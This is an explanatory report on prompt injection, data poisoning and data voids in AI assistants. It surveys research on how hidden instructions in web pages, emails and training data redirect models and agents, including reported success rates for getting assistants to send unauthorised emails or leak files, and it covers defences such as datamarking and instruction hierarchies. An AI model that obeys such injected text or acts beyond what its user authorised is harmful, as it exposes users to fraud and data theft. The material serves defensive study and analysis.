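# Prompt injection, data poisoning and data voids in AI assistants

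## How assistants take in text written by strangers

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a product that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. It is built around a language model, which is a program that produces text. To be of much use, an assistant has to take in a great deal of text written by people its user and developer don't know. This text includes the web pages used to train the model, the pages the assistant finds when it searches, and the emails and documents it opens during a task. Some of the people who write this text want to influence what the assistant says or does.

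Attackers have two main methods. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data, or in a collection it searches, so that the model later behaves or answers as the attacker wants. A data void is a subject or search term for which few or no reliable pages exist. It can arise without anyone intending it, but whoever fills it first has little competition.

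### Tokens, the context window and the agent's loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge amount of raw internet text. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, they usually then train it on a much smaller set of example answers, and after that on human judgements about which answers are better. These later stages turn a predictor of web text into something that answers questions, but the model still receives one sequence of tokens and continues it one token at a time.

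That sequence is the context window. It holds all the information available to the model, apart from what training stored in the model's internal numbers. The developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, usually come first, followed by the user's message, the assistant's earlier replies and any documents that the software has fetched. In NIST's example, a financial assistant's context contains an instruction to be concise, two questions about a company's accounts, the answer to the first question and two documents from a database. NIST traces many security weaknesses in such applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

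Developers label the parts of the input with special markers that show where the system prompt ends and where the user's turn begins. But the markers are tokens too, and a model learns only imperfectly how much weight to give them. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed the subject closely, describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers reworded attack text to look less like the format a model expects inside a given label, while keeping its meaning the same to a human reader. Average attack success across their test set fell from 61% to 10%, so those models were relying partly on how a passage looked, and not only on its label, to decide how to treat it.

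In retrieval, software searches the web or a document collection and places the results in the context window before the model answers. Tool calls let the model use other software, for example to search the web, open a file or send an email. Since a model can only produce text, the developer specifies a format for requests. When the model's output contains text in that format, ordinary software around the model reads the tool's name and the details of the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again.

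An assistant that works through this loop over many steps is an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that keeps state from one turn to the next, plans sequences of actions and changes its surroundings through tools. Each pass through the loop adds text to the context, often from outside, and everything already there affects the next step. Hostile text that arrives at step three can therefore redirect steps four to twenty.

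### One request and three points of entry

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare two little-known medicines for a rare skin condition and to email the result to a relative. The assistant can search the web and can read and send email from the user's account.

At the start, the context window holds the system prompt and the user's request. The model outputs a search, and the software runs it and adds a list of results. The model then outputs a request to open two of the pages, and the software adds their text too. By then the user's words are a few dozen tokens among several thousand. The model writes a comparison and outputs a request to send it. The software may pause for the user's approval. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the company's agents often do this before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase.

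A stranger's text can first enter this task through training, months before the user types anything. A seller of one of the medicines might have spread favourable falsehoods across web pages that a developer later collected. The model could then repeat them even though its context window contained no suspicious page. The attacker must be able to insert or alter some of the training data, which can be feasible because developers scrape data from many public sources. Some datasets, as NIST points out, are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its content. Later stages of training are also vulnerable because they may use answers and ratings from many human contributors.

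In return, the attacker gains influence over every copy of the model. The influence can be narrow, such as a wrong summary whenever a certain name comes up. It can also be a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Routine testing would probably never include a trigger such as the brand name of an obscure medicine. NIST's documented cases from real use are older and cruder. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because of what users had taught it. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning after release, so the attackers could see results quickly. Someone who poisons web pages today has to wait for a developer to collect them and train a new model.

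Search is a faster route. The seller publishes a page that compares the two medicines and leaves out the worst side effects of one. The page contains no trick. The search engine ranks it, the software adds it to the context, and the model summarises it faithfully. The attacker only needs a page that the search will find, which is easier when there are few other pages on the subject.

Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, used the name of a small Texas town, Harrold-Oklaunion, to show how little competition there can be for a search term. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results, but most of those on the front page came from services that automatically generate a page for every town in the country. In February 2018 Bing received so few searches for the name that Golebiewski and boyd thought most were probably their own. They judged that anyone with a new website and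 a little search optimisation could reach the front page with relative ease. Being there mattered because fewer than 3% of Bing searches led anyone to the second page. A search for a pair of obscure medicines has much the same weakness, and a user who gets a finished paragraph from an assistant may never see how few substantial results the search returned.

The same lack of written material can spoil the answer even when no attacker is involved. If the search returns nothing useful, the model may fall back on what it retained from training, or build a comparison from a page about a different drug with a similar name. The honest answer would be that no good comparison exists. Golebiewski and boyd found several kinds of data void, only some of which manipulators cultivate on purpose.

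The third way in is through the pages the assistant opens while doing the task. One of them may describe both medicines accurately but also contain a passage, invisible to human visitors, addressed to any AI system that reads it. The passage might be an instruction to recommend one medicine, which would have a similar effect to the planted page. It might instead be an instruction to search the mailbox for something private and send it to a different address. Because the user asked for an email, sending one would not look out of place.

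Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated attacks of this sort on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications that they built around the model GPT-4. When a user opened Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, text on the current page could control the model even if the user could not see it. Their catalogue of delivery routes goes well beyond web pages:

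- an email that a mail assistant processes on arrival
- code in a public repository
- a snippet that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat
- an image with instructions inside it
- a short first instruction that sends the model to fetch a longer one

An attacker's possible gains grow with the assistant's permissions. Greshake and colleagues list stolen data, fraud, slanted summaries and denial of service. They also describe a worm, in which an assistant that can read and send mail could pass the malicious text on to the next inbox. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, on a similar range of aims, from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to making it leak private data or login credentials. Greshake and colleagues also note that the attack takes less technical skill than earlier attacks such as backdoors, and almost no knowledge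 of the model.

| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can gain | In the medicine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (data poisoning) | Some of the text or ratings that train the model | A lasting false belief or a hidden trigger in every copy of the model | The model has learned that one medicine is safer than it is |
| Search (planted material, easiest in a data void) | A page or document that the search will return | A false or slanted answer on that subject | The comparison repeats a seller's page, or rests on almost nothing |
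| The task (prompt injection) | Any text that the assistant reads while it works | Whatever the assistant's tools and permissions allow | A hidden instruction changes the verdict, or sends private mail to a stranger |

In both the search and the task, the attacker controls a web page. NIST describes the capability behind indirect injection as control over resources that a model will take in at runtime. The planted page makes a false claim about medicines, while the hidden instruction tells the assistant what to do next. A filter that looks for instructions will therefore let the false claim through, and a fact-checker could confirm every visible sentence on the page with the hidden instruction and still miss the attack.

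The entry points also overlap over time, since a page that someone plants for today's searches may end up in next year's training data. Many agents also save notes between sessions, and Chu describes how a hostile document from a routine web search can corrupt those notes and influence an unrelated session weeks later. In the medicine example, the assistant might send a correct comparison, and the damage might appear a month later when the user asks about something else.

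### Names, and the difference between injection and jailbreaking

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate some text and instead obeyed a contrary instruction inside the text. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that the trick was a security problem, because companies were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Within days, people used prompt injection to make a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which replied to any mention of remote work, threaten to overthrow the president.

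Willison took the word "injection" from an older flaw in databases. If a program builds a command in SQL, the language of many databases, by pasting in a user's entry, an entry that contains a command can delete a table. Programmers reliably prevent this by passing the entry separately, as a parameter, which the database never treats as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought such a fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs.

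Goodside's examples and the attack on the recruitment bot were direct injections, in which the attacker typed straight into the system. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023 for cases in which the application retrieves content that contains the instruction. The user is the attacker in a direct injection, but is usually the target of an indirect one and has only asked for a summary or a comparison.

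Jailbreaking, which is distinct from prompt injection, is when a user gets a model to break its own rules, for instance by placing a forbidden request in a fictional scene. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection attacks an application and requires trusted and untrusted text to be joined. A user who coaxes the medicine assistant into explaining how to synthesise a controlled drug is jailbreaking it. A visitor who gets a pharmacy's chatbot to drop the pharmacy's instructions and write limericks has carried out a direct injection, whereas the invisible passage on the medicine page is an indirect injection.

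Some organizations define these terms differently. An earlier *LLM01* entry in OWASP's well-known list of security risks gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. NIST treats jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack among others. OpenAI's definition of prompt injection covers only attacks by a third party, someone other than the user or the AI, so it excludes direct injection. Anyone comparing two published figures for "prompt injection" has to check which definition each one uses.

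The term "data void" comes from web search and predates the current assistants. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined it, and he and the researcher danah boyd described it in a May 2018 report. According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, the two had noticed people creating collections of pages around novel terms, apparently to attract curious people. The name refers to the missing content these people exploited and to the black hole that seemed to result.

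### How practitioners rank the threats

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose lists of leading risks many software teams use as checklists. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten for applications that use language models. Prompt injection ranked first, as in the earlier editions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full ranking, with data and model poisoning fifth and misinformation seventh. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical indexes that many retrieval systems search, are ninth.

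Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's top ten rests mostly on opinion. Cyber Security News reports that the project gave a vote of practitioners about 75% of the weight and incident data about 25%. The data came from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it or victims did not notice it, and the ranking does not show which explanation is correct.

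Misinformation, by contrast, is among the leading risks by number of incidents, yet it ranks only seventh in the combined ranking, up from ninth. OWASP's category covers any credible but wrong output, whatever the cause, so it includes both a model's unprompted errors and the bad comparison of two medicines that a planted page or an empty search could produce. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an assistant more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth to third. In comments OWASP published with the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

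## The case that the weakness is built in

Many security specialists think that training and filtering will never fully remove prompt injection, because the weakness comes from how language models work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, set out this view in December 2025 in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It warns developers against the comparison that gave prompt injection its name. Databases have a complete fix for SQL injection, so developers who think the two flaws are alike will expect a similar fix for language models.

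### What the database repair does

Suppose a clinic's website lets staff look up patients by surname. A careless programmer builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + entry + "'"
```

If a receptionist types Smith, the database returns every patient called Smith. The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops, but the person at the keyboard can type a quotation mark too. The surname O'Brien ends the name early by accident and causes an error. An attacker ends it early on purpose and adds further conditions or commands, which the database runs with the website's privileges. The repaired version passes the entry as a parameter and leaves a placeholder in the command:

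```
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the entry, and then only compares the entry with the surnames in the table. Nothing anyone types can change that structure, so the programmer doesn't have to predict attacks or recognise them.

David C illustrates the equivalent problem in a language model with a recruiter's system. The developer tells the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then supplies a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The developer can put the CV in a labelled block, but the label is only more tokens in the same sequence. David C writes that in a model there is "only ever 'next token'". The software never fixes the structure of the task first and then adds the CV purely as content. The developer also can't stop the CV from influencing the output,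 because a score that ignored the CV would be useless.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the source of the rewording experiment that Willison described, suggests that the labels don't do the placeholder's job. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels, such as "user" and "tool output", and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. The researchers then labelled messages from real users as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

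In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, hidden commands succeeded 2% of the time when they registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when they registered most strongly. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and larger models may follow labels better. But in these models, at least, an attacker could outweigh the label by imitating the way users write.

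In Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares this weakness to one in AT&T's telephone network in the 1960s. The network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a 2,600-hertz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce, gave callers free calls from pay phones. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this kind of attack kept working until a redesigned system, which became standard in the 1980s, put the control signals on a separate channel. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), makes the same comparison. Schneier thought that language models could not yet be given a similar separation, because much of their usefulness comes from letting what they read change what they do.

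### The inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests a different model for prompt injection, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, let users specify a file for debugging output.

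University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, where it recorded how much computing time people used. Ordinary users had no such permission, but they could name the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

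Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities, which are like keys that combine the name of a file with permission to use it. Under such a system, the user has to give the compiler a key to the output file, and can't give it a key to the billing file because the user doesn't have one.

An assistant with access to a mailbox is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger who sends an email can't read the user's other messages, but the assistant can. A programmer can settle whose permission the compiler uses by attaching the right key to each request. But a model's request to send an email depends on everything in its context window, including the stranger's text, so there is no reliable way to tell whose request it is. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

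Developers can make attacks less likely, and they can limit the harm with ordinary software that restricts what the assistant may do. Some risk will remain, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate it. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection.

### When the email contains no trick

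*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026, revised November 2026) argues that it is too narrow to describe the attack as an instruction in a place where only data should be, as this report has done so far. The paper starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test result to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer.

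Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject whose information or interests are at stake, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition that makes the flow acceptable, such as consent). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five parameters to an agent's actions to ask whether payments and replies, as well as disclosures, are appropriate.

One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Suppose a finance clerk has told an assistant to pay any refund with that approval. An employee sends receipts for €640, bank details and the sentence about the department head. The assistant could receive exactly this email in two different situations:

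| Parameter | Honest email | Hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An employee who made the trip | An employee who stayed at home |
| Receiver | The employee's bank account | The employee's bank account |
| Subject | The employer, whose money it is | The employer, whose money it is |
| Type of information or action | A payment of €640 | A payment of €640 |
| Transmission principle | Approval that the department head gave | Approval that nobody gave |

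Neither email contains hidden text or tries to override the clerk's instructions. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not help the model here, because the sentence about approval is data, and the clerk asked the assistant to act on such data. Denying the assistant access to the content of emails would stop both the fraud and the honest refund.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe three ways to break the norms. The hostile refund email misrepresents the flow by supplying a false value for one or more of the parameters. They tested this kind of attack by giving an email assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks that did not authorise it to send anything. An automated attacker wrote emails, received feedback on each failure and tried again. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Most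 often it succeeded by making a stranger's claim of permission look like the user's own words. The attacker had up to 45 tries per scenario and knew the assistant's standing instructions, so the 96.7% figure applies to a persistent and well-informed attacker. Still, its first email worked 61.4% of the time.

An attacker can also manipulate the norms, in which case the email may describe the request accurately but give misleading reasons for treating it as legitimate. It might ask the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. If that is true, a quick confirmation serves the user well. Attacks of this kind reached a 79.0% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the result as exploratory because their automated attacker also kept adding false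 claims of permission.

The remaining way is to mix flows, putting a request the user has authorised in the same message as one the user has not. In 100 scenarios, a colleague asked for a routine internal task and for a message to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Nobody had designed the messages to deceive, and one plain sentence prevented most of the failures, so these results are weak evidence of a permanent flaw.

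The same caution applies to their comparison of 4,200 pairs of emails. In each pair, one email falsely claimed that the user's assistant had authority to reply, while the other was neutral, for instance saying that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors made by Meta could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. But the detectors received only the email, without the information they needed about what the user had authorised. When given a task that only involved reading, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones. So most of its errors had little to do with the false claim. The model was too ready to send email, and nothing in the argument implies that training couldn't correct that.

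### Whether the dilemma is a proof

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian infer that anyone who defends an agent faces a dilemma. If the assistant accepts the sentence about approval, it will pay the fraudster, but if it rejects the sentence, it will turn away the employee whose approval was real.

The revised paper puts this formally. Call everything the assistant can observe, including the results of any checks, *o*, and suppose that *o* is the same in the honest and the hostile case. The assistant then pays with the same probability, *p*, in both:

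- chance of paying in the hostile case: *p*
- chance of refusing in the honest case: 1 − *p*

The two chances of error add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. An assistant that always responds the same way to the same observation will get one of the two cases wrong every time.

The proof applies only if an attacker can create a case where the action is wrong but the assistant receives the same information as in a case where it is right. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that every deployment has such a pair of cases. In the refund example, the assistant could tell the two cases apart by looking up the approval in the company's records or asking the department head. They reply that any one check covers only some claims, while attackers can invent new contexts without limit. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents act with less supervision. That seems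 likely for agents that deal with many outsiders, but it is a forecast, and the "always" in their title depends on it.

The theorem also leaves out how often each case occurs. If one such email in a thousand is false, a company that pays them all loses €640 and refunds 999 honest travellers, and most companies would accept that. But the proportion of false emails will rise once people learn that the sentence works.

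### What "structural" can mean

Writers often call prompt injection structural without saying which of several claims they mean. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, observes that instructions and data are all tokens and directly concludes that prompt injection is "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". At a 2026 conference, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel called it an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Statements like these could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own argument: that nobody can currently guarantee a model's resistance, that no filter can anticipate every attack, or that some messages would defeat even a perfect reader.

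#### No guarantee exists today

David C's diagnosis and the label experiments support the claim that there is no guarantee. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn it into a theorem. A standard model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "send" starts with the same numbers whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose a detector has to judge from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

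½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are inside the model. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. Pant and colleagues add that training can cover only a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker has an unlimited supply. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore can't certify good behaviour on all the others.

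That is a sound reason to say there is no guarantee. But Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible. This doesn't follow, because a model may well respond correctly to a phrasing its training never covered. In their own small test, two modest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. The theorem also doesn't apply to designs whose structure keeps trusted and untrusted text apart, or to systems in which separate software decides which actions to allow.

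A system can have security guarantees even if the model inside it has none. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, assumes a worst-case model whose obedience the attacker controls, and uses proof-checking software to work out what an agent built on it could leak. Marking untrusted text gives no protection with such a model, but withdrawing risky tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted prevents leaks, under stated assumptions. The proofs cover agents that fix their plan before they read untrusted text, but not those in which the model chooses every step. Web agents are harder to protect in this way because a web page already mixes trusted and untrusted content when the agent first looks at it, as Jagielski, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*.

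Any guarantee also depends on what counts as a failure. In one of Dongol's cases, a user tells an agent to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A hostile email that isn't a meeting request gets the agent to send the calendar anyway. Dongol doesn't count this as a leak, since the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If the agent also sent a password reset code, that would be a leak, because no honest request would have produced the code.

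#### No filter can list every attack

The claim about filters is clearly true of lists of forbidden phrases because, as David C points out, an attack can be reworded in endless ways. But many current filters are trained classifiers, which can recognise wordings that weren't in their training data, so endless rewording doesn't prove the claim for them. They can still fail in practice. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes a detector that blocked a harmless confirmation message and, when set to keep false alarms rare, let almost every injected text through. This is evidence against one particular detector, and a different one might do better.

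Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a more general result about software that rewrites prompts before a model receives them. They treat all possible prompts as points in a connected space. Each prompt *x* has a danger score *f(x)* and is safe if that score is below a threshold τ. The software, *D*, must leave every safe prompt unchanged and give similar prompts similar rewrites.

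A gradual path from a safe prompt to a dangerous one passes through a prompt whose score is exactly τ. *D* leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and because it can't make sudden jumps, it must leave this one unchanged too. Its score therefore stays at τ, so *D* can't bring every prompt below the threshold.

The proof has passed a check by Lean, a proof-checking program, but it shows less than the paper's subtitle, *Why Prompt Injection Defense Wrappers Fail?*, might suggest. It guarantees only that a defence will fail on some prompt exactly on the border. Proving that a whole region of dangerous prompts survives requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises. Bhatt and colleagues also list defences their result doesn't cover, including training, human review, checks on the model's output and filters that block a prompt outright, which is how many injection detectors work.

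*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to filtering harmful content from both the prompts and the outputs of language models. The result concerns harmful content in general, and a theoretical barrier is little guide to how often a given filter will miss a real attack.

#### Some cases are ambiguous even to a perfect reader

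Only Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument supports this claim, and it isn't really about language models. An experienced human clerk who had the refund email and no way to check it would be just as likely to get it wrong. A new kind of model would not help, but access to the approval records would. OpenAI has come to a similar view from its own experience of attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-developed attack to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

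The line hidden in the CV is unambiguous, because any recruiter who saw it would know that the candidate was cheating. Learning to ignore such lines would improve a model, but the model would be just as likely as before to pay the false refund.

### The parallel claim about training and search

Some experts make a similar argument about data poisoning and data voids. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, treats untrusted training data and untrusted input as the same weakness. Developers train models on text that almost anyone may publish, search tools retrieve more of it, and nothing on a web page marks a false sentence as false. A developer could restrict both training and search to vetted publishers, but the assistant would then know less, and in a data void there may be no vetted page to find. Developers have more choice about relying on open publishing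 than about mixing instructions and data, because they can select, rank and compare sources without redesigning the model. All three threats therefore arise from text written by strangers, but a proof about tokens or embeddings cannot be used to judge how easily someone can plant a falsehood.

### Replies to the structural view

A common reply is that people are deceived too, and employers still give them responsible jobs. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It later compared an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer expects some customers to lie and therefore limits how much the worker can refund.

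The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading because scams exploit human inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that the vendor ought to fix. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan also think people are much harder to fool than AI. A drive-through worker who hears an order for a burger and the contents of the cash drawer will not hand over the money. People can draw on instincts, social norms and job training, and they tend to stop when something feels wrong. These defences do sometimes fail, and Schneier and Raghavan recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their staff.

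The comparison with people works well for the refund email, where a human has no advantage, but badly for the CV. It also leaves out how widely a successful trick can spread. A story that fools one clerk may fail on the next, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and different models seem to share many of them. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent their best emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 unchanged to other models, they worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

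Others reply that the architecture may change, as the telephone network's did. David C explicitly limits his diagnosis to current models, and in 2024 Schneier expected that someone would eventually find a way to separate data from commands. Researchers have already built models that represent the two differently, starting at the first layer, as in *ASIDE* (2025). Schneier and Raghavan say that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them.

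This is a good answer to the claim that the flaw is permanent. But even a clean separation of instructions from data would conflict with how people use agents. A user who asks an assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's document wants it to treat some of the data as instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that an agent's saved memories, skill files and exchanges with other parties are all meant to guide what it does.

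Finally, a defence may be good enough without a proof. The history of buffer overflows, in which overlong data spills into memory and the computer runs it as code, gives this reply some support. Pant and colleagues say engineers took about three decades to bring the problem under control, using a series of partial measures that attackers could each get around. SQL injection is a less encouraging precedent. It had a complete fix, but David C recalls that websites suffered a decade of break-ins before it became rare.

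Whether a defence is good enough depends on how much damage an attack could do and how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. That risk may be acceptable for an assistant that plans meals but not for one that can move a company's money. Attackers who learn from their failures will succeed more often than this, so a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks isn't enough to show that a defence will stop them.

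## The case that training and safeguards can make attacks rare

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of AI assistants, hope to make prompt injection uncommon enough to live with, as people live with fraud, but they don't promise to eliminate it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says injection will probably never be fully solved, but argues that the company can keep making attacks harder until the practical risk falls a long way. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5, it called even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk and said it was aiming for agents that could do high-value work without much danger of injection.

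Someone can accept most of the structural diagnosis and still think that training and safeguards can make attacks rare. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) repeats that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. How much better they can get depends on how the defences work.

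### Marking the stranger's text

The easiest defence is to change the text the model reads, without changing the model itself. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to do this. In the simplest, called delimiting, the software puts a symbol before and after the untrusted document, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey anything between the symbols. This has the same weakness as the quotation marks in the clinic's database command, because an attacker who guesses the closing symbol can type it too.

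Datamarking inserts a marker between words throughout the document. With a caret, "take with food" reaches the model as "take^with^food", and the system prompt instructs the model to treat text in this form only as material to work on. An attacker can no longer end the marked passage by typing one symbol.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) raised doubts about why this works. In tests on Google's Gemini models, the researchers inserted markers every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. They found that the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hidden command. A marker in the middle of a familiar word leaves fragments that the model has rarely encountered in instructions, although it can still summarise the email fairly well. The researchers expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

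By 2026 developers relied much more on training, and the older additions helped less. In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including the "sandwich", which repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. The sandwich made the small model GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On a version that OpenAI had already trained to resist attacks, the additions improved robustness only a little and caused a larger loss of ability, and some reduced both.

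### Training a ranking of whom to obey

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They trained models to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then anything a tool returns. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers, between the system and the user. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that the developer has told not to give answers away. When a pupil asks for just the answer to a quadratic equation, a model that follows the hierarchy helps the pupil factor the equation instead.

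Guo and colleagues define the rule with sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, starting from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

In the medicine example, the system message might rule out any response that discloses private mail. The user's request narrows the remaining responses to comparisons of the two medicines. If a web page then contains an instruction to reveal a private email, none of the remaining responses would follow it, so the instruction has no effect.

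But a hidden instruction might be only to present one medicine more warmly. Neither the developer nor the user mentioned warmth, so the sets overlap, and the formula as written would allow the instruction. In its plain-language account, OpenAI is stricter and says a model should ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output. The difference matters because a seller's instruction can do harm without contradicting anything the user said.

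Willison (2024) reported that Johann Rehberger had found the first version of the hierarchy made little difference to common attacks on GPT-4o mini, and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

OpenAI's 2026 training data, also called IH-Challenge, is an attempt to teach the ranking more reliably. The company had identified three ways for such training to go wrong:

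- A model may break a rule because the rule is complicated, which teaches it nothing about whom to obey.
- An AI judge that grades the responses may make mistakes, and the model in training can learn to exploit them.
- A model can score well by refusing almost everything.

The tasks are therefore very easy. A trusted message might tell the model to answer only yes or no, or never to reveal a PIN, and a less trusted message is designed to make it break that rule. A short Python program checks whether the response followed the rule, so no judge is involved.

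A second model, without safety training, writes the hostile messages. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on the program's result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then produces several responses to the final message. The program scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the successful kinds of response more likely. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder to resist because they have to work on the model in training as it improves.

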